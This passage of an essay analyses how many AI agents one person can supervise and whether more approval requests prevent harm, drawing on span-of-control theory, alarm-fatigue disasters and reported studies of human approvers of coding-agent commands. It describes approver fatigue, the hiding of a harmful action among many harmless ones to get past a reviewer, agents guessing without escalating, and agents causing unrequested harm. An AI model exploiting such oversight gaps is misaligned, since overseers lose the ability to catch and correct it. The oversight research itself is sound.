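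After the second aircraft was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, which meant a return to a single approver. Waiting for approval would often have been too slow against a ballistic missile, but Iraq fired no more of them. Despite his criticism, Hawley still thinks a high degree of automation is necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because operators who try to control each shot could be overwhelmed.

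Defenders of advance authority can reply that the Patriot is an extreme case because nobody can undo a missile launch. They would grant authority in advance only for acts that are reversible or have tightly bounded effects. The Army's doctrine also reserves some decisions for the commander. Under this approach, the engineer's agents would only have to give notice to archive a table, but they would need approval to delete it.

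This reply is convincing for most of the agents' work, which rarely involves anything like an incoming missile. Even in an emergency, agents can often take a limited step first. The agent that found a password in a public file can disable the password immediately and leave the engineer to decide whether to shut down the affected service. A mistake would lock some people out for an hour, which is usually much better than leaving the password usable while the engineer works through a queue.

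But whether an act is reversible depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If the old orders table is needed only for an annual tax return, nobody may miss it for 11 months, long after the 30 days for restoring it have passed. The engineer should keep the archived copy for at least a year, or treat the move as a deletion and require approval.

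## How many agents can one person supervise?

Under all four views, somebody has to spend time on the agents' approvals, questions or notices, so each depends on how many agents one person can supervise. FEMA considers five human subordinates per supervisor ideal, while Anthropic's Fermat experiment gave a single lead 999 helpers. The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things.

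### Where the rule of five comes from

In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that the average brain is most effective when it handles three to six other brains. *Relationship in Organization* (Graicunas, 1937; first published in 1933) quoted Hamilton and tried to support the rule with mathematics. It argued that managers underestimate their burden because they count only one relationship for each subordinate.

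Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He has a direct relationship with each of them. He also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which Graicunas called cross relationships. Tom may also deal with them as a pair, which counts as two group relationships because speaking to Dick in front of Harry differs from speaking to Harry in front of Dick. Tom therefore has six relationships to manage.

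With n subordinates there are n direct relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, which add up to

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

A fifth subordinate more than doubles the total. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four.

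The formula doesn't prove this, because Graicunas assumed his conclusion. He assumed that a supervisor could watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. The totals also depend on how one counts. If each pair and each group counts only once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships instead of 100.

A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out time. Tom may go for months without dealing with Dick and Harry as a pair, then spend a whole day on a problem that involves only Dick, so counting possible relationships can't show when his day is full. For 100 agents the formula gives more than 10^31 relationships, nearly all involving groups of agents that will never interact.

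Graicunas recognized that the limit depends on the work. A British infantry general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another, so the general's job was easier than the formula implies. The management writer Lyndall Urwick included this condition in the rule itself, saying that nobody can directly supervise more than five or six people *whose work interlocks*. A later article, *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), likewise excluded the lowest level of supervision in business, where people do repetitive jobs and the supervisor can check each person's output figures.

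Urwick's condition is the most useful part of this theory for supervising agents. One person may be able to supervise a hundred agents that each answer a different customer, because their work hardly interlocks. Agents that change the same database can easily interfere with each other, but most pairs of them still won't. If each of 100 agents affects only two others, only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs matter. Software that records which agents use which tables can find most of those pairs, so the engineer doesn't have to remember them.

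### Small spans make long chains

In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), Herbert Simon pointed out that keeping spans small conflicts with another popular piece of advice, to keep the number of levels in an organisation small, because smaller spans require more levels. In a long chain, two people who need a decision that affects them both may have to go up several levels to reach a supervisor they share. Simon complained that both principles sound sensible but neither helps a manager decide how far to follow it.

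With a span of five, 100 agents have 20 supervisors on the first tier, four on the second and one person at the top. If every pair of agents is equally likely to conflict, only 4% of conflicts are between agents with the same first-tier supervisor. The second tier can settle another 20%, and the remaining 76% pass through all three tiers. With a span of ten, 91% of conflicts reach the top, but there are only two tiers.

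Giving each supervisor fewer agents doesn't protect the person at the top from conflicts between agents unless the company groups the agents well. If it puts all the agents that use the sales database under one supervisor, that supervisor can settle most of their conflicts. This may justify giving a supervisor more agents, because one supervisor with 12 agents that share a database can settle conflicts that two supervisors with six agents each would have to escalate.

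### What studies of real organisations found

In the 1950s the sociologist Joan Woodward and her colleagues surveyed 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex, England. First-line supervisors had an average of 48 workers in mass production, 23 in firms that made single items or small batches, and 15 in plants with continuous processes, such as chemical works. The more successful firms tended to have spans of control near the middle for their type of production. The survey covered one region and found only a correlation, but its results are hard to reconcile with a universal limit of five or six subordinates.

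Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty (2005), in *The Many Faces of Span of Control*, studied public education, where schools have several goals at once. They found that the relationship between span of control and performance depended on which goal they measured. Similarly, giving each person more agents to supervise may increase the number of finished tasks while making it less likely that anyone notices a harmful one, so a company should measure both before deciding that a span works.

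### Fan-out

Robotics researchers start from time instead of relationships. Their measure, *fan-out*, is the number of robots that one person can operate at an acceptable level of performance:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. If each agent works for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of an engineer's time, the engineer can attend to 19 other agents during those 57 minutes, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20.

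This is an upper limit because it assumes that the agents stop one after another in perfect order. If the 20 agents stop at random moments and some answers take longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average of about 12 minutes from question to answer, including three minutes of the engineer's work. Three or four agents are idle at any time, and the engineer is busy for 87% of the day.

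In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. Waiting time includes both the time a drone spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices it needs help. If each stop adds six minutes of waiting to the three minutes of interaction, the fan-out in the example drops from 20 to about seven. In their simulations, including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening.

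That last result should concern companies that rely on automated review, since an engineer who sees only the exceptions also has little idea of what the agents were doing beforehand. But the correction is too severe for much of the agents' work. A drone burns fuel while it waits for instructions, whereas a coding agent can save its work and wait overnight with almost no harm. The company could reasonably use the simple formula for the question about time zones, but it should count every minute of waiting when an agent has found a password in a public file.

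### One person and a hundred robots

A person can direct far more robots by giving orders to groups rather than to each robot. *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines a field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, at an Army training site built like a town. One commander chose tactics for groups of ground robots and drones, and software worked out what each robot should do. The commander completed the missions, although their estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Because the study had only one commander, it shows that this is possible but not how many people could do it.

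*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an online experiment in which people without special training steered large simulated swarms whose robots all obeyed the same command. They did better when the screen showed very simple information about the swarm instead of details of each robot. A standing order similarly lets one person direct 100 agents at once, but the number that person can supervise is limited again when individual agents run into problems the order doesn't cover.

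In practice, the number of robots changes as some fail and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people cope with such changes. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and viewers reported its colour and rated how hard the task felt.

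Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number increased by eight or more, and rose when it decreased by that much. People also found a clip somewhat harder than usual if the previous one had slightly more drones, possibly because the earlier effort had tired them.

The task was artificial, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring while the operator dealt with new problems. They say no single limit on swarm size applies to every task. Still, the result is a reason to add agents a few at a time. A company should be especially careful when one engineer takes over all of a colleague's agents at once, for example to cover a holiday.

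Choosing which robot to help also takes attention. In *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), software observed which robot a person chose to control when there were only a few, then used what it had learned to choose for them in a larger fleet. In a study with 12 participants, this helped people with a simulated navigation task. Similar software could help an engineer with 100 agents, but it would also learn the engineer's bad habits, such as always answering the easiest question first.

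### How many problems the agents solve themselves

Economists have a formula for the same question in ordinary firms. In the model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers handle the problems they can solve and pass the rest to someone who knows more. Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg later used it to study how the economy as a whole sorts people into workers and managers. If each worker meets one problem per unit of time, the number of workers that one person can support is

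span = 1/(h(1 − F)),

where h is the time the person spends on each question and F is the share of problems that the workers solve themselves. If each agent meets one problem an hour and a question takes three minutes, h is 0.05.

| Problems the agents solve | Agents per person, no slack | Agents per person, busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 50 |
| 95% | 400 | 200 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

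Only the right-hand column is realistic, because it leaves time for meetings, breaks and busy periods.

The fan-out formula gives nearly the same answer. An agent that solves 80% of its problems has a question every five hours, or 300 minutes, and 300/3 + 1 = 101. The formula adds one agent because it assumes that an agent stops working while the person attends to it.

When agents already solve most problems, a small improvement lets one person supervise many more of them. Going from 95% to 99% solved multiplies the number by five. But two things can cancel the gain. The remaining questions will tend to be harder, and if each takes 12 minutes instead of three, one person can support only 100 agents that solve 95% of their problems. Agents may also work faster. If each handles five problems an hour instead of one, the 400 agents in the table drop to 80.

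The third is that an agent may not know when it needs help. In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem always recognises this and asks. Suppose instead that an agent can solve 80% of its problems, guesses at 15% and asks about only 5%. A company that looks at the escalation rate would conclude that one person can supervise 400 agents. Those agents would then make 60 guesses an hour without the supervisor knowing.

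The formula also treats every escalation as a gap in the agent's knowledge. An agent that wants to delete an old table may know that nothing uses it, but if the company reserves deletions for a person, the agent still has to ask. If 2% of problems need approval regardless of what the agent knows, one person can support at most 1,000 agents with no slack, however capable the agents become. The only ways to raise that limit are to grant authority in advance or make each approval quicker.

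Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Their AI can either work on problems as they arise or help others solve them. If autonomous AI is only good enough for routine work, people move into solving the exceptions, and firms become smaller and less productive. If it is as good as the people who used to solve the exceptions, people move back towards routine work, and firms become larger and more productive.

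The second result reverses the usual form of supervision, because people would be asking the AI for help. This could well happen with technical questions, such as why a test keeps failing. It doesn't mean the AI would approve its own deletions, because these models put the person or machine with the most knowledge at the top and don't require anyone to answer for a decision. A company that needs an accountable decision-maker may have to keep a person above agents that know more than that person does.

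### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Robotaxis are one of the few large fleets of autonomous machines for which a company has published the number of support staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stated that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

But the assistants work as a pool, and none is assigned 43 particular cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request and any available assistant answers. The ratio also includes cars parked or charging and leaves out the mechanics and other staff who keep the service running.

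It is more useful to compare hours of assistance with rides. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of assistance a week, and the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides, or about 34 for each hour of assistance. If every request took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer about three and a half requests per ride. If requests took a minute and the assistants were busy half the time, they could answer fewer than one. The staffing level therefore doesn't show whether cars ask for help several times a trip or hardly ever.

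All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people assist their vehicles, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its ratio of 43 cars per person reflects very capable cars, very quick answers or assistants who are close to their limit.

According to the companies' letters to Markey, so few people can be enough partly because the vehicles don't depend on a quick answer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter says its cars keep working on the problem after requesting help and settle the vast majority of requests before a person answers. Wang and colleagues recommend this behaviour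 for agents.

Waymo also matches each request to an assistant with the right certification. The simplest requests include checking whether a car is clean, while a team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. The assistants only give advice, which the car can reject. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

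A coding agent's request will often take longer to answer than a robotaxi's. An assistant can see from a camera image that a road is closed, but an engineer may have to read code and old messages before deciding whether to delete a table. If a robotaxi's request takes 30 seconds and an agent's takes three minutes, someone who can support 43 cars could support only about seven agents that ask equally often.

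A pool of engineers works well for the agents' simpler questions, because any engineer who knows the company's rules can answer them. It works less well when requests depend on each other, because they may go to different engineers who each see only one. The ratio is an average for ordinary days and doesn't reflect events like a city-wide blackout, when many cars can send requests at once.

According to its letter, Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. This is a sensible precaution. Pausing low-priority agents, as Reid and colleagues advise, would similarly reduce the load on the people supervising them.

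### A steady percentage of a growing total

Salesforce (2026) analysed businesses that used its Agentforce product between February 2025 and April 2026. The average number of agents per business nearly tripled and the number of customer service chats the agents handled grew 170-fold, while the share of chats that went to a person held steady at 32%.

Salesforce presents this as a sign of growing trust. But because the share of chats escalated held steady while the number of chats grew 170-fold, people receive about 170 times as many escalations. If people used to answer every chat, the agents have still removed about two-thirds of the work, but if the agents attracted customers who would otherwise not have contacted the company, the escalations are extra work. Coding agents are more like the second case when a company uses them for work that nobody would otherwise have done.

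The steady rate also shows that more experience with agents doesn't necessarily let one person supervise more of them. One plausible reason is that companies gave the agents harder work as they improved. The average agent could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end of the year. In the economists' formula, the agents' knowledge may have increased without raising the share of problems they solve, because the problems also got harder.

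These figures probably overstate how well the agents perform. Salesforce included only businesses that used agents every month, so the data leaves out any company that gave up on them because of too many escalations. The percentage also doesn't show how many of the other chats ended with a correct answer, because a customer who accepts a wrong answer doesn't ask for a person.

### How many agents people run now

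Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of people who use coding agents ran only one or two at a time. Even people who ran more than three spent 80% of their time with a single agent. Jellyfish suggests that they may have reached the limit of their attention, or that the other agents were working in the background and needed little help. If attention was the limit, one person might not be able to supervise many more agents, but if the agents needed little help, one person could probably supervise more. Usage data can't easily separate these explanations.

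The numbers are much higher at Anthropic, with six agent hours for every employee hour across the company and 19 in its research organisation, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's study. These are averages of what people did, and they don't show that anyone can supervise 19 agents well. The agents' long waits for human input suggest that many employees already start more sessions than they can keep busy.

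The study found that the company deleted or reverted code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is some evidence against a collapse in quality, but people don't revert mistakes they haven't noticed. The rates also can't show what would happen if each person supervised twice as many agents.

Supervising agents involves more than answering them. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees turning to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. According to PyTorchKR, the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. None of the formulas includes this work, because they count only the time spent on each robot or question. An engineer who spends an hour a day maintaining a dashboard has an hour less for escalations, although a good dashboard may make each escalation quicker to settle.

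### Finding the number for one team

A company can estimate its own limit by starting with a few agents and recording how often each one asks a question and how long the engineer takes to answer. The answer time should include the time the engineer spends finding out what the agent was doing.

Suppose an engineer supervises 20 agents for a 40-hour week. The agents escalate 160 times, and each case takes six minutes. That is four escalations an hour, which take 24 minutes. If the company wants supervision to take at most half of the engineer's time, the engineer can supervise about 25 agents.

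The company should add the next five agents gradually and measure again, because new agents that share a database with the first 20 may cause those agents to escalate more questions, as well as escalating their own. It should also check a sample of the decisions that the agents didn't escalate. Otherwise the agents that most often guess instead of escalating will appear to need the least supervision, and the company will give the engineer more of them.

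At this rate each agent asks once every five hours. The engineer could supervise all 100 agents in the same half of the day if each agent asked only once every 20 hours, or if each case took a minute and a half to settle.

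## Does asking a person more often prevent more harm?

An engineer whose 100 agents each ask only once every 20 hours will never see most of what they do. Requiring approval for every action gives the engineer more chances to catch mistakes only if they read the hundredth request of the day as carefully as the first. Control room operators have struggled for decades to give every alarm that kind of attention.

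### Too many alarms

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but, according to the commission, never solved the problem.

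The operators' mistakes had more important causes than the alarms. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The Commission also blamed poor training and confusing procedures. But the 100 alarms didn't correct the operators' belief that the valve was closed, and they made it harder to find the information that would have.

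The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded on 24 July 1994, after alarms had been sounding for five hours. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes a system of 2,040 alarms, most of which appeared as "high" priority even though many only gave information. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excess of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

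### How many alarms one person can handle

Two documents set the usual limits. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their main targets for each operator.

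| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, after an upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

The average is so low because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with". Above 100, according to the guide, the operator is likely to stop using the alarm system; the rate at Milford Haven was about 250 in ten minutes.

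By these standards, the engineer with 100 agents would be overloaded quite early. Eighteen requests an hour is three every ten minutes, which counts as poor even though a person who needs three minutes for each could just keep up. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can sit idle while its approval request waits, whereas a refinery keeps running while the operator reads an alarm.

These limits are averages over at least 30 days, so a console can meet them even if its operator is overloaded for several hours. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms at one operator's console in the 12 hours before the fire. The same console had averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour the previous day. One of the 3,712 alarms warned that a drum was filling with liquid. It had high priority and its own colour, but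 it was among 55 alarms that arrived in about seven minutes, and the operator asked colleagues to check the drum only after a second, more serious alarm.

One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a refinery could meet the target for time in flood even if one operator spent an entire shift in it. ISA has said it intends to add targets for individual floods, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). A company that counts its engineer's requests should also look at the worst ten minutes, not just the monthly average.

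### What happens when someone removes alarms

If too many alarms cause people to miss the important ones, removing some should help. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute, with nine alarms producing 85% of the activity. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, but the average rate fell by only 26%, to just over seven alarms every ten minutes.

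Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and concluded that alarm reduction had been less successful than expected, apparently because it also deprived operators of information. If agents ask less often, an engineer who no longer gets requests to change the sales database may likewise lose track of what is happening in it. A log or a daily summary could supply much of that information without requiring an answer each time.

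A heart unit at Boston Medical Center silenced low-level warnings that nurses had learned to ignore, and upgraded the ones that mattered so that a nurse had to respond (Whalen et al., 2014). Audible alarms fell by 89%. The staff found no harm from missed events, and emergency calls for resuscitation halved. Chance could explain the halving, because such emergencies are rare and the study only compared one unit before and after the change, but the staff clearly didn't need most of those alarms.

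The hospital's changes fit a principle in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. Many approval requests don't meet this standard. If an agent keeps asking to run the same test command and the engineer always says yes, the engineer does nothing in response except click.

Reducing the number of requests isn't enough, because a person can still misread those that remain. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey point out in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (2015) that alarm counts don't show whether an operator could respond to a particular alarm during an upset. They ask 35 questions about each critical alarm, from whether the operator would notice it to whether they could work out the cause and act. The review takes about 15 minutes per alarm. A company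 could ask similar questions about the request its agents send before deleting a table.

### Rare dangers are easy to miss

Even a rested person with plenty of time tends to miss things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who rarely found anything gave up searching sooner.

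This *rare-target effect* is another reason to doubt that more requests mean more safety. Suppose 20 requests include two dangerous ones. If the company adds 180 harmless requests, the dangerous ones fall from 10% of the total to 1%. At the miss rates from the luggage experiment, the engineer would miss 30% of them instead of 16%, even without being tired. Reading a command is different from searching an image, so the miss rates won't be exactly the same. But dangerous commands are probably rarer than one in 100, which makes the problem worse.

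Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on mistakes helped people keep finding rare targets. Planted errors could therefore train approvers as well as test them, if approvers are told immediately what they missed.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct evidence so far on people who approve agents' actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment, approving its commands as they went. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

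People stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Some users reject prompts for reasons unrelated to danger, so a low catch rate may partly reflect chance. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would stop about 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers did much better than that at first, but after 50 prompts they were hardly better than chance. This comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people doing different work.

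The published counts suggest that a person may add little to the classifier. People stopped only six of the commands that auto mode had allowed, while auto mode stopped 800 that people had approved.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding every tester's judgement to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed. They tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, which makes a second check weak. An engineer who received only a few doubtful cases a day might read them more carefully than these testers did, so the figures don't rule out a useful human check after auto mode.

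### How far to trust the study

The sample is large, so the 13.6% is fairly precise for these testers and commands, but it is less certain to apply to an engineer with real customers. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the artificial codebase they were working on, and a person protecting their own database would probably be more careful. But the testers also knew they were in a study, which usually makes people try harder, and the command was meant to be obvious.

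The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, some tested early in their sessions and others late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. If the fall is real, it could come from tiredness or from the rare-target effect, since someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one. A break would help with tiredness, but might not help a person who has stopped expecting danger.

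Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. A classifier designed to block destructive actions is well suited to catching clear dangers, but auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues chose. Nobody knows how people would have done on those requests. Anthropic's study is therefore good evidence that people are poor at checking long series of commands, but weaker evidence that software is good at it.

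It also doesn't show that approval is worthless. In the earlier example of table deletions, where one in 1,000 is a $100,000 mistake, an engineer who catches 17% of the mistakes saves $17 per request. One who catches 5% saves $5, which is what three minutes of their time costs. A careless approver takes only a few seconds, so even a very weak check may pay for itself when so much money is at stake. But the check became weak because the approver also had to review harmless requests.

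### People switch the questions off

The testers had to answer the prompts, but ordinary users can avoid them. By June 2026, half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

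A policy of asking about everything may therefore lead people to avoid being asked at all. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. EEMUA 191 describes a similar point at which a control-room operator will probably abandon the alarm system. A company can forbid the bypass, but approvers who wanted to switch the questions off will then have to click through them.

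People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its prompts for individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, and that is probably part of the explanation. A plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because they would rather fix the sales report first, while a request to run a standard test gives them nothing to improve.

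In these figures, asking about a plan is about 13 times as likely to change what the agent does as asking about a command. But the 39% isn't a catch rate, and a 3% rejection rate could be reasonable if the other 97% of commands were fine. If the engineer has time for only one question about a job, it is usually better for the agent to ask about the plan, although it still needs approval for any irreversible step.

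### Harm in real sessions

In data from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged real sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how serious the harm was, with 7 standing for something like deleting rows from a live database, and the other how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

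The difference also held at lower severity levels. These were real users with their own work at risk, so the comparison avoids the experiment's main weakness.

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode has a serious weakness, because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one manual session in 1,000 but three auto mode sessions in 1,000, perhaps because agents in auto mode work for longer. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so manual approval would be slightly safer per session. Auto mode is safer per session as long as its sessions are flagged less than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

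The users also chose their own mode. A company with 100 agents could get a more reliable answer by randomly assigning similar jobs to the two modes and counting the harm from every job.

### A model in which people tire

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, works out what would happen if reviewers got worse with every request beyond a certain number. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. A language model gives each action a risk score, and a guard program sends every action that scores above a threshold to a person.

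The person's reliability after n reviews, meaning the chance that they catch a dangerous action, is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the person catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. After 65 reviews they catch only one dangerous action in five, and stay at that level.

Raising the threshold for asking a person makes the guard program allow more dangerous actions without asking, while lowering it leads the person to approve more of them by mistake, so the safest setting is somewhere in between.

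| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than escalating 64%, because 60 of the 125 reviews happen after the person's catch rate has fallen to one in five.

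Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption. When Turan left fatigue out and treated missing an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as making a needless request, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. People who disagree about how often agents should ask may therefore disagree only about how much requests tire the approver, and not about the agents.

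Anthropic's experiment gives the assumption some support. After 50 prompts, its testers' catch rate was less than a third of the early rate, which is close to the decline in the model. But the testers' catch rate started at 17%, compared with 100% in the model, so real results could be much worse than those in the table. The model also doesn't include rest breaks, so a person who reviews 80 actions in a week is as tired as one who reviews 80 in an hour. This is too pessimistic for an engineer whose requests arrive slowly.

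Of the 83 actions labeled "dangerous", 52 needed approval but didn't need to be blocked, such as installing an unfamiliar software package. A careful person might approve many of these, yet in the model every careless approval counts as a danger that got through. When Turan had a language model label the full set of actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A company has to decide what it considers dangerous before its engineers can catch every dangerous action.

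An attacker could also exploit an approver's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Turan compared a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions with one that escalates 26%. When the approver had capacity for 25 escalations and the attacker used 50 harmless actions as cover, the harmful action got past the approver 40% of the time under the first guard and never under the second. With 250 harmless actions, both guards failed about 80% of the time. Escalating less forces the attacker to use more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

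### When a narrower rule catches more

A company choosing between a narrow rule and a broad one can compare them with a simple formula. Suppose the narrow rule sends the engineer N dangerous actions, of which the engineer catches a share n, and the broad rule sends B, of which the engineer catches a share b. The broad rule catches more only if

B × b > N × n.

Based on the catch rates from Anthropic's testers, the engineer might catch 17% of the dangerous actions they see under the narrow rule (n) and 5% under the broad rule (b). To catch as many, the broad rule must send the engineer at least 3.4 times as many dangerous actions. If the narrow rule covers more than about 30% of all dangerous actions, no broader rule can make up for the lost attention, because too few dangerous actions remain. If some mistakes do far more harm than others, the company should compare the total harm instead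 of the number of mistakes.

For example, suppose the agents attempt ten equally harmful actions a month. If a narrow rule covers eight of them, the engineer catches 1.4 on average. If the agents ask about everything, the engineer sees all ten but catches only 0.5 on average. Even 1.4 out of ten is far too few, so most of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as backups, a sandbox or software that refuses the action. After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that the safety of a plant should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

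The formula also shows when more requests help. If the engineer gets two requests a day, a third will hardly affect their attention, and b will be almost the same as n. Any new request that might reveal a dangerous action is then worth considering. More requests are also worth considering if a narrow rule misses most of the danger, as it could when a company has just started using agents and doesn't yet know what they get wrong.

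A company deciding which requests to drop could start with the most frequent ones, as the petrochemical plant did. But it shouldn't drop a request merely because the engineer always approves it. If 999 of every 1,000 table deletions are fine, the engineer may approve every deletion for years. Asking about deletions will then seem as pointless as asking about test runs, even though a bad deletion costs $100,000 and a bad test run wastes a few minutes.

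## Do escalations get stuck at the top or lost on the way there?

An engineer can drop requests about test runs and keep those about table deletions, but the deletion requests still have to reach the engineer. A request can wait for one overloaded person, or someone lower down can wrongly close it. The most detailed evidence of how this happens comes from official inquiries into disasters, in which investigators compare recordings, call logs and testimony to work out who knew what at each minute.

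### One officer with too many jobs

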